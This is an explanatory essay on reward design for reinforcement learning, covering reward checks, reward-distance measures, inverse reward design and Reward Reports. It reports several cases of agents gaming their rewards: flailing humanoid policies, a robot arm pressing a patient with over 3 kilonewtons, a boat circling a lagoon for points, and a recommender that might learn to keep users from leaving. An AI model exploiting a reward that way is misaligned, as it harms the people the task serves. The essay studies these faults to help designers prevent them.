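The two BIRD developers who judged whether robots had completed their tasks also rated naturalness, meaning whether a robot did the task in the way they expected. They watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced each one. The sample included 67 learned policies for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of these policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward for walking or crawling. The raters judged all nine unnatural, including some in which the robot flailed frantically.

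To check whether poor training explained this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The reference reward itself therefore permits these movements. Whether they count as failures depends on the objective. Flailing may be fine for a robot that only has to cover ground, but probably not for one that works among people.

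Assistax is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm helps a patient. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on another Assistax reward, based on human preferences. That low score could have revealed the problem, but the search did not use the preference reward.

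The raters' judgements of completion correlated much more strongly with the benchmark score on the simple tasks of Meta-World (0.78) than on Assistax (0.36) or HumanoidBench (0.26). The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark (an average of 0.45 against 0.24) because a clip often doesn't show whether the tool touches its target. On HumanoidBench, they gave lower scores (0.10 against 0.33) because they didn't accept the rewarded movements as walking. The Assistax correlation is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.76.

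Replacing the raters with a model doesn't solve the problem. For poor policies, the image-reading model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings. But for high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on the model's ratings therefore gets its least accurate feedback when choosing among its best candidates.

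### The case for trial and error

Knox and colleagues still accept trial-and-error tuning when watching an agent changes the designer's idea of what the task is, provided that the reward changes only to match the new idea. For example, a designer may not think of carsickness until a test passenger feels ill.

Some evidence supports this defence. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published driving rewards, and suggest that trial and error had probably removed them. In Booth and colleagues' study, half of the participants pointed out an error before changing their reward. One realised that a heavy penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was punishing the animal on its way back to the water. BIRD's developers watched clips and discovered inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome. But none of this evidence comes from a comparison with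 designers who couldn't watch. More than half of Booth's participants still ended with an invalid reward, so watching probably works better for blatant faults than for subtle ones.

Knox and colleagues also accept trial and error for a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of solving the task, not defining it. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help the algorithm. The mathematical support is strong if the shaping is potential-based. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of any two patterns of behaviour that begin from the same mix of starting states. The proof covers both fixed policies and agents that are still learning.

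Other shaping rewards have no such guarantee, so the team has to check the trained policy against the true reward. If the team also uses that check to choose between policies, it can become another target for optimization. Most of the methods in BIRD did not give the language model the reference reward but used it to choose the winner, so they selected policies that scored well on it, regardless of its flaws.

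Designers might also do better with feedback on the reward than with more training runs. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could see the return their weights gave to recorded flights and which flights an expert preferred. Six also saw a score for how well those returns matched the expert's preferences. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

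The groups were tiny, and the spread of results in the second group implies that one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The score also saved little work, since participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

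## How can a designer test a reward against the objective?

Watching a trained agent tests the reward and the learning algorithm together. A designer can also test the reward without training an agent, by calculating the return it gives to a described drive. If a bad drive gets a higher return than a good one, the reward is wrong, whichever algorithm optimises it.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for reward functions. They used driving as their example, but the checks apply to other tasks too. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

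| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that they are harmless | Define the true reward and the shaping reward separately, use a safe form of shaping, or drop the hints |
| 2. Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return | Change the reward until the order matches |
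| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours taking risks that people would refuse | Change the reward until the accepted risk matches |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that earns reward | Stop rewarding the habit |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters | Add the outcome |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
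| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to improve an agent's performance | Tune only the shaping reward, or change the reward only to measure outcomes better |
| 8. Incomplete description | The published account omits reward terms, ending conditions, the discount factor or the length of a time step | Write out the whole problem and the reasons for each choice |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications from 2017 to 2020, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten papers in detail. Only one described its problem fully, so they usually had to ask the researchers for missing information. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly used shaping. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those 13 closely and found that none separated the shaping from the true reward.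 Only three of the eight reported the return their agents earned.

These figures describe academic work from several years ago, so the proportions may well have changed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks. It describes them as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests that programs which generate critical traffic situations could be a first step towards automating them.

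### A crash and a parked car

The second check can be simple. Suppose the reward on a 20-kilometre trip is 1 for every 100 metres driven and −50 for a crash. A car that drives well for half the trip and then crashes gets 100 − 50 = 50, while a car that stays parked gets 0. The trip that ends in a crash has the higher return, though almost anyone would rather leave the car parked.

Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return. One added 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Another subtracted 50 for a crash, but a parked car lost about 3,700 before time ran out, mainly for not travelling at the desired speed. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where a crash matters much less. The researchers had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but most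 of the gaps are so large that reasonable changes to those assumptions would not reverse the order.

If the designer raises the cost of a crash to 500, crashing halfway earns −400 and the order is right. But a real car doesn't crash on every trip, so the third check considers how much risk the reward accepts. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose the rest end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

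200p − 400(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 2/3. Once more than two trips in three succeed, the reward favours driving. At that point the car completes two trips for every crash and also covers half of the trip on which it crashes:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = 2.5 × 20 km = 50 km.

In this example, the car receives a reward of 10 per kilometre, so a crash penalty of 500 cancels out the reward for 50 kilometres of driving.

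Two of the nine published rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. The stricter one favoured driving once the car could average 1.02 kilometres per crash, and the other required only 0.11 kilometres. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes once every 2,000 kilometres, which is about 2,000 times less often than the stricter reward would allow. So none of the nine rewards required driving as safe as that driver's. To require it in the example, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 20,000.

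The comparison is a little unfair because a person's average includes many kilometres of easy road, while the two rewards came from short, difficult manoeuvres. The more lenient reward was for a turn of about 20 metres across a junction. Crossing safely returned 0.8, crashing returned −10.1 and waiting until time ran out returned −1. The reward therefore favoured crossing over waiting even if almost one crossing in six ended in a crash, which is an unacceptable rate.

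A realistic crash penalty could stop the car from learning to drive. A beginner that crashes every 30 kilometres might earn 300 between crashes and then lose 20,000 in each one, so it would soon learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The low penalty is then a temporary shaping measure, and the definition of the task doesn't have to change with the car's skill.

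A reward can pass both comparisons and still be wrong. In the example, a car that always stops halfway earns an average of 100 per trip, the same as a car that completes half of its trips and cancels the others before they begin. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes, since a cancelled trip leaves the passenger at home. The crash test can't reveal this fault because neither car crashes.

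To check for loopholes, the designer takes a recorded drive in which a trained agent shows a bad habit, changes it as little as possible to remove the habit, and calculates both returns. For example, if the car follows a slow lorry for ten minutes in the original, it would overtake the lorry in the edited version. A higher return for the original suggests a loophole. This method is more rigorous than guessing why the car behaves badly, but someone must first notice the habit and recognise it as bad.

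### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A program can directly compare two complete reward functions. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but leaves the best policies the same, so subtracting one function from the other isn't enough. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which is unaffected by both kinds of change.

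EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states chosen independently at random and A is a random action. If R includes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average in the brackets includes Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), so the shaping cancels. The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps:

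EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A designer could use it to compare a true reward with and without a proposed bonus. A distance clearly above zero means the bonus is not purely potential-based shaping.

Comparing rewards directly can reveal differences that training would miss. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a penalised "cliff" along one side. When every move went as intended, both rewards had the same best policy, but when the agent could slip, the best policy for one of them took a detour away from the cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards was 0.27, although agents trained on them without slipping could have behaved identically.

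In another experiment, a simulated object had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers trained models to reproduce the true reward, measured how far each model was from it, and then trained agents on the models. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near a distant false goal, where it was higher than at the real goal. The table gives EPIC distances computed on steps taken by a randomly moving agent, by an expert and by a mixture of the two, followed by the trained agents' return under the true reward.

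| Reward used for training | Random steps | Expert steps | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Model trained on reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Model trained on preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Model trained on demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Trained models with a small distance also had good returns, even after the researchers moved the wall. But Mirage looked better than any of them on random or expert steps, because neither set often included the false goal, and only the mixture exposed the fault. Gleave and colleagues knew where they had put the fault, but a designer with an unfamiliar reward wouldn't know which steps to include.

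They also prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where K is larger if the chosen steps poorly represent those that the best policies take. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by 100, so the distance must be tiny before the theorem guarantees much.

### Taking the environment into account

EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works. This is useful if the environment may change, but it can make a harmful difference between rewards look small. For the agent that divides its time among three states, the true rewards are (1, 0, 0) and the proxy rewards are (1, 0.2, 0). If all steps between states count equally, the correlation is about 0.98 and the EPIC distance about 0.09. But if the agent can choose only between time shares of (0.2, 0, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), the proxy favours the second,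 which earns 0.1 less true reward per step. That loss is small compared with the rewards themselves, but it is the most this agent could lose.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, address this with a family of distances that take the environment into account. One of them uses the standard form

c(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the total reward that a fixed policy, such as random movement, would collect from state s. The average covers the next states S′ that the action can really lead to. The program divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them.

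A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, as a share of the range of returns possible in the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no such upper bound. STARC's guarantee applies to only one environment, so a designer who moves a car to a town with different traffic has to measure the distance again.

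*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced an intermediate method called DARD. It was designed to address EPIC's use of steps far from a learned reward's training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. DARD also uses the environment's real transitions, but it has no proven limit on the loss. Skalse and colleagues compared the three methods on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance.

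Reward distances are harder to compute for larger tasks. Exact EPIC needs the reward for every possible transition, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as feasible only in small environments. In others, a program has to estimate the distance from samples. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm, two equivalent rewards came out about 0.9 apart instead of 0. An unrelated reward came out at about 1.4, so the order was still useful, but the 0.9 alone would have been misleading.

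The main obstacle for a designer is that all these distances need a true reward to compare against. Without one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and placing more trust in large groups that agree. This approach is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on the same people's judgements can easily share mistakes.

### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

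Nobody has a true reward for driving, but people can often say which of two drives is better. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward agrees with such judgements:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

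Suppose a person ranks four options for the 20-kilometre trip from best to worst: a successful trip, staying parked, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash halfway, and a certain crash halfway. The four options make six pairs. A successful trip always earns 200 and staying parked earns 0.

| Cost of a crash | Return from the gamble | Return from a certain crash | Coefficient | Distance per crash at which driving beats parking |
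|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 185 | 50 | 0.33 | any |
| 500 | 140 | −400 | 0.67 | 50 km |
| 2,000 | −10 | −1,900 | 1 | 200 km |
| 20,000 | −1,810 | −19,900 | 1 | 2,000 km |

The coefficient already reaches 1 at a penalty of 2,000, even though that reward favours driving with a crash every 250 kilometres. It is the same for the last two rewards because the list has no gamble with a smaller risk. Comparing the car that always stops halfway with the one that cancels half its trips would expose another fault. The person prefers the second car, but the reward gives both cars the same return, so adding this one pair lowers the coefficient from 1 to 6/√42, or about 0.93.

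Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend comparing runs that differ widely, for example by recording partly trained agents with different rewards. In the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues used, scores from 12 runs correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. The runs should also have the same mix of starting states. Otherwise, potential-based shaping can reverse their ranking without changing which policy is best.

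In a study of the same grid, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards after seeing an expert's ranking of 12 runs. With only the reward functions to compare, they chose the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent with a chart of the rankings as well. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart added. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success that the researchers used to judge the agents. Real experts are less consistent, and collecting their rankings takes time that the study didn't count.

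The 2026 study, in which practitioners tuned the reward for landing a spacecraft, used human judgements from one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants who saw the coefficient designed more successful rewards and reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. But Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight reward terms they supplied were sufficient. If those terms omit an outcome that matters, no choice of weights can add it, although a low coefficient may show that something is wrong.

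They also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference between the returns. In three simulated control tasks, the resulting models matched or outperformed models trained with the usual method. A model trained this way may fit its training pairs very well, so the designer needs to test it on other pairs.

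### Tests after training

A designer can't predict which policy a learner will find by calculating returns in advance. After training an agent, the designer can check which parts of the reward affected its behaviour through ablation, which means removing one term at a time and training again. The designer has to compare the new agents by their outcomes, because removing a term changes what the return measures. If a car trained without the lane bonus drives just as safely and arrives sooner, the designer can remove the bonus. If the car no longer learns to steer, the bonus was helping it learn, but it still may not belong in the definition of a good trip.

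Ablation can miss terms that overlap. A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both discourage damage to the car, so removing either may change little even if removing both would lead to far more damage. The number of runs needed to test every pair grows quickly with the number of terms. With eight terms and five training runs per version, removing each term singly takes 45 runs, including those with the full reward, and removing every pair takes another 140. Ablation also can't reveal an outcome the reward left out.

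To test a reward against the objective, a designer has to measure outcomes that the reward omits. If a self-driving car's reward covers progress and collisions, the team could record how closely the car passes cyclists, how hard it brakes and whether passengers use it again. The robot arm that pressed on a patient with more than 3 kilonewtons scored well on its reference reward, but a force reading would have exposed the danger. If the team also uses the force reading to select policies, the final test needs another measure or new situations.

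Some outside measures of driving already exist. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that a cautious safety driver may take over more often and so prevent collisions. This lowers the distance per disengagement but raises the distance per collision. The two figures are therefore more informative together, but neither accounts for how difficult the roads were, and both leave out most of what makes a good trip.

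Rare failures also take a lot of driving to rule out. If crashes happen independently at a rate of one per 2,000 kilometres, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−d/2,000). A team would need to drive about 6,000 kilometres without a crash for that chance to fall to 5 per cent, and this result would only support a claim that the car is safer than the drunk teenager. Any change to the car's policy could make the earlier driving irrelevant as evidence of its safety.

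Knox recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return separately during training, so the team can see when shaping starts to compete with the task. Adding the outside measures to the same graph helps locate other faults. For example, if both returns rise while passengers complain more, the supposed true reward probably omits something they care about.

All these results depend on where the team tests the agent and how well the agent has learned, so the team has to repeat the tests when it changes the roads or the learning algorithm, even if the reward stays the same.

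## How can a reward be interpreted in the light of the objective it serves?

The designer of a reward for a self-driving car has certain roads in mind and tests the reward on them, but the car will later meet roads the designer never considered. The formula still produces a number there, even if nobody intended that number to mean anything, so someone has to work out what the designer wanted. In one proposal, the car does this by treating the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted. In another, people write down what the reward is for and revise it as they watch the system in use.

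### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed the first proposal in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that designers choose a reward because it makes the system behave well in the training environment, which covers the situations they considered. The written reward is then good evidence of what the designers want in those situations and poor evidence of what they want in others. They compare this to conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

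In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ. The features φ record what happens on a drive, such as its length in minutes, and the weights w set how much each feature counts. Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the weights the designer writes down. The probability of writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average of the features when the system follows w̃ in the training environment. The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour scores well under the true one. The number β sets how good the designer is at this. At β = 0 the designer picks at random.

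Bayes' rule turns the formula round, so that the car can infer the true weights from the written ones:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

P(w*) is the probability the car assigned to w* before it was given the written reward. Z(w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Without dividing by Z(w*), the car would favour true rewards that give every behaviour a high score.

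Suppose the test town has two routes to the station. The main road takes 10 minutes and the road past a school takes 8. The designer can write a reward that sends the car along the main road or one that sends it past the school, and writes the first. The car considers two possible true rewards. If the school matters as much as three extra minutes, the routes score −10 and −11. If it doesn't matter, they score −10 and −8. With β = 1, the chance of writing the main-road reward is

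e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹) ≈ 0.73 if the school matters,
e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.12 if it doesn't.

If the car initially assigned equal probability to both possibilities, it now assigns a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86 per cent, to the school mattering.

Now the car moves to a town where one road crosses a river at a ford. The written reward has no penalty for driving through water. But the test town had no ford, so a reward with a heavy penalty for water would have produced the same test drives. The missing penalty therefore leaves the car's beliefs about water unchanged.

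### From doubt to caution

The car's uncertainty about water affects its route only if its planner takes account of it. Suppose the car assigns a 2 per cent probability to crossing the ford being as bad as 100 extra minutes. The ford route takes 8 minutes and the bridge route takes 12. On average, the ford route is equivalent to 8 + 0.02 × 100 = 10 minutes, so a car that maximises expected reward takes the ford. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a car plans with the average of the possible rewards and ignores how widely they differ.

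Their robots instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior distribution and plan for the worst of them:

best drive = argmax over drives of [min over sampled w of w·φ(drive)].

At worst, the ford scores −108 and the bridge −12, so the cautious car takes the bridge. If the 2 per cent probability is accurate, the expected-reward car makes the better choice. But that figure came from the car's starting beliefs and no test drive supports it, which is a good reason for caution. Sampling can also fail, because if the car draws 50 sets of weights, there is a 36 per cent chance that none penalises water.

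Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the car measures each route against the bridge, the ford is 4 better or 96 worse, so the ford's worst case is −96 and the car takes the bridge. If it measures each route against the ford, the bridge is 4 worse or 96 better, so the bridge's worst case is −4 and the car takes the ford. The car takes the reference route unless the other is better under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they used average behaviour in the training environment as the reference, which makes the robot favour what its designer has already seen.

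They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step, because a worst case for the whole journey requires a single sample that is pessimistic about every unfamiliar kind of ground at once.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid called Lavaland. A robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off grass and lava, but its designer forgot that lava might exist. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers counted how many runs touched lava.

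In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable weight for it. The second version imitated a loophole, using two sensors that had always agreed during training. One now registered lava as the target, and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it preferred a target that both confirmed.

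The harder versions removed the lava label. The robot received 50 measurements from each cell, and the designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear formula for these values to 1,000 examples of safe ground. In the other, they trained a classifier to identify the terrain and attached the values to its outputs.

The cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal ones and did nearly as well with raw measurements as with labels. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it had to give lava a label and sometimes labelled it as the target. If it makes that mistake for one lava cell in ten, a map with ten lava cells has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one false target.

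The experiment is good evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence about real designers, because none took part. The written rewards were picked at random in the simple versions and set by hand in the harder ones. The method also requires solving a planning problem many times, and the true reward has to be close to a weighted sum of the features the robot knows about.

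Caution can also make a robot miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. A car built this way might refuse every new road surface. They expect the robot to do better by asking the designer when it meets something new. That seems right when a car comes to a ford, but less practical when it is travelling at 60 miles an hour.

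### When the designer chose badly

Designers don't always choose well even for the situations they had in mind. Some of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study did not.

Suppose the designer in the test town wanted the fast route and wrote the main-road reward by mistake. The probability that the car assigns to the wrong conclusion, that the school matters, then depends on β. It is 54 per cent at β = 0.1, 86 per cent at β = 1 and over 99.99 per cent at β = 5. Someone has to set β, and if they overestimate the designer's skill, the car will be too confident that the mistaken reward was intended.

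Loopholes in the training environment are a more serious problem. When OpenAI's team trained a boat to play CoastRunners, the lagoon was part of the training environment. An inverse reward design system would calculate that circling in the lagoon is the best policy under the score, and take this as evidence that the team wanted circling. The model assumes that designers foresee what their reward will produce, but OpenAI's team had not foreseen this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their error model is simple and suggest replacing it with one that allows for systematic mistakes.

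The method is therefore most useful in situations that did not arise when the designer tested the reward. Unlike worst-case training with an assumed correlation, it needs a model of the designer.

### Two jobs a designer may be doing

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues make a different criticism of inverse reward design, which is that even if a system infers perfectly what its designer wants, other people may want something else. They argue that a technical method alone can't reconcile the competing interests in a city.

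They also doubt that there is always one correct reward to infer. Several definitions may survive ablation, and each may work technically while reflecting a different view of the designer's role. In their dishwashing comparison, someone building a dishwashing machine can reorganise the kitchen, while someone teaching a child to wash dishes leaves the job as it was.

Suppose one dishwashing robot earns its reward from a stain sensor and another from a person's corrections at the sink. Both may produce spotless plates, so a cleanliness test would not distinguish the robots. But the first can ruin wooden spoons without losing any reward, so the household may have to stop buying them.

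Gilbert and colleagues describe the same choice for self-driving cars. At a four-way stop, a car could rely only on its distance from other vehicles, or also on hand gestures and where pedestrians are looking. Distance is easier to learn from, but if one company runs most of the cars in a city, everyone else has to adapt to what those cars detect. They quote Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that can cope with someone on a pogo stick.

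They conclude that such a plan would privatise the roads. One remark is weak support for that conclusion, although they have a precedent in jaywalking, where pedestrians gave up most of the street to cars. The teacher's role is not always better either, since a car that learned from existing drivers would learn to speed. A city may have good reasons to change how its roads work, so the argument is strongest against developers who make that change through a reward function without telling anyone.

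### What goes into a Reward Report

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers set out such choices in a Reward Report and provides a template with six sections. The last column of the table applies the template to the car that drives to the station.

| Section | What the designers record | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them | The operator and launch date |
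| Optimisation intent | The goal, the rewarded and unrewarded measures, and known failures | Rewards arrival; monitors how closely the car passes cyclists |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can object | Cyclists, residents and a complaints procedure |
| Implementation | How they measure the reward terms and why they chose the weights | Why a crash costs 20,000 |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and the standard required | Distance per crash |
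| System maintenance | When they will revise the report, and every change so far | A review if close passes double |

The template calls the unrewarded measures oversight metrics. Designers have to explain why they left each one out of the reward and why it still needs watching.

Designers also name the events that will make them reopen the report, such as an oversight metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. They then record each change and the reason for it in a changelog. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference from earlier documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time. The white paper adds that designers should list the rewards they considered and rejected.

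*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also recommends Reward Reports, as a way to connect a released system's overall performance with specific design decisions. It extends the idea to systems not trained by reinforcement learning. If a company keeps retraining a model on data from its own users, it is in effect rewarding some behaviour, even if it hasn't written a reward function.

### Diesel lorries at a motorway exit

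The follow-up paper includes example reports for a traffic controller, a chatbot, a film recommender and a game-playing program. The traffic example imagines that Caltrans, California's transport department, uses a system called Project Flow at a motorway exit near Oakland. The system advises connected self-driving cars how to accelerate, so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic around them. Its reward at each step is

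25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0),

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and h is each controlled car's gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds. Smooth traffic at 25 metres per second earns 25. A car that follows half a second behind another loses only 0.05, so it takes 20 such cars to cost as much as slowing all the traffic by 1 metre per second. The example states that the stakeholders agreed on the weights but gives no reason for this exchange rate, although the template asks how designers chose the scaling.

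In the story, the system goes live in January 2021. By February it is doing worse than the simulation predicted, and the team extends the stretch of road it models from 500 to 800 metres. In April, officials notice that the system holds back diesel vehicles. They start to record diesel traffic separately but do not change the reward, because accidents and complaints have not risen. In mid-May they note that diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly. Four weeks later, residents of nearby Emeryville are complaining about lorries on their streets, and the cities call an emergency meeting.

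The oversight metric did show the fall before the emergency, but the officials had set no threshold that would force them to act on it. The same figures showed less diesel congestion because the lorries had moved outside the area that the reward measured, and this could easily pass for good news. Emeryville also had no seat at the regular meetings Caltrans held with Oakland and Berkeley.

All of this is invented, so it is not evidence that a Reward Report would catch such a problem in practice. It does show what designers would need to decide in advance, including who attends the meetings and how large a change requires a response.

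### A chatbot with missing entries

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Gilbert and colleagues prepared its report with help from Meta's team. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and Meta planned to use these ratings in later training. The report's entries on how Meta measured the components of the reward and on engineering tricks are blank. Meta had not published a retraining schedule, and its team had not named any event that would lead it to revise the system.

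The existing entries give good reason to distrust the ratings. Users gave a thumbs up to 4 per cent of the larger model's messages, marked 1.15 per cent as off topic and 1.1 per cent as nonsensical or incorrect, and used the other complaints even less. More than nine messages in ten therefore had no rating, and users may have rated only the best and worst. Meta's paid testers also had limits, since they held conversations of only 15 messages and were less likely than ordinary users to call a reply rude.

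### Rewarding watch time

Video recommendation shows why designers accept imperfect signals. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues imagine an app that starts a new video whenever the user skips one or reaches its end. The system uses the user's viewing history to choose the next video, and its reward is total watch time.

This reward is easy to learn from as well as to measure, because each video brings a new number within minutes. If a user skips a video about golf after three seconds, the system has learned something about the user's interest in golf before the next video starts.

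Watch time doesn't measure whether people are glad they watched. If one user watches a repair video for 4 minutes and then fixes a tap, while another watches for 40 minutes and regrets it, the second visit earns ten times the reward. Watch time also doesn't measure how the supply of videos changes as creators learn that outrage and conspiracy hold attention. Gilbert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback, because the activity changes in response to the system while the system's designers treat it as fixed.

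Planning further ahead might help if regretful users eventually leave. If each leaves for good after a week, they spend 7 × 40 = 280 minutes, while a satisfied user who returns every day for a year spends 365 × 4 = 1,460. A system that plans over a year would then prefer the satisfied user. But if regretful users also return every day for a year, each spends 365 × 40 = 14,600 minutes, and the longer horizon makes the problem worse. Gilbert and colleagues warn that a system with a long horizon could learn to recognise when people are about to leave and intervene to keep them.

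Gilbert and colleagues cite press coverage that YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of watch time a day, with over 70 per cent of views coming from recommendations. Those figures suggest that a company can raise watch time very effectively. The evidence of harm is less direct and includes a *New York Times* investigation that linked YouTube's recommendations to political upheaval in Brazil. They leave open whether harm on such platforms comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos or from a company's choice of what to optimise. They also note that these platforms mostly relied on prediction models retrained on viewing data rather than full reinforcement learning.

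Changing the signal can create new problems. The follow-up paper observes that promoting posts likely to attract long comments has very different effects from promoting posts likely to attract "likes". It cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article about Facebook's attempt to make its platform healthier, which, according to the headline, made it angrier. A long comment may express interest or anger, and a count of comments doesn't distinguish the two.

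MovieLens, a film site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997, offers a better documented alternative. It asks users to rate films from half a star to five stars and orders its recommendations by

0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity.

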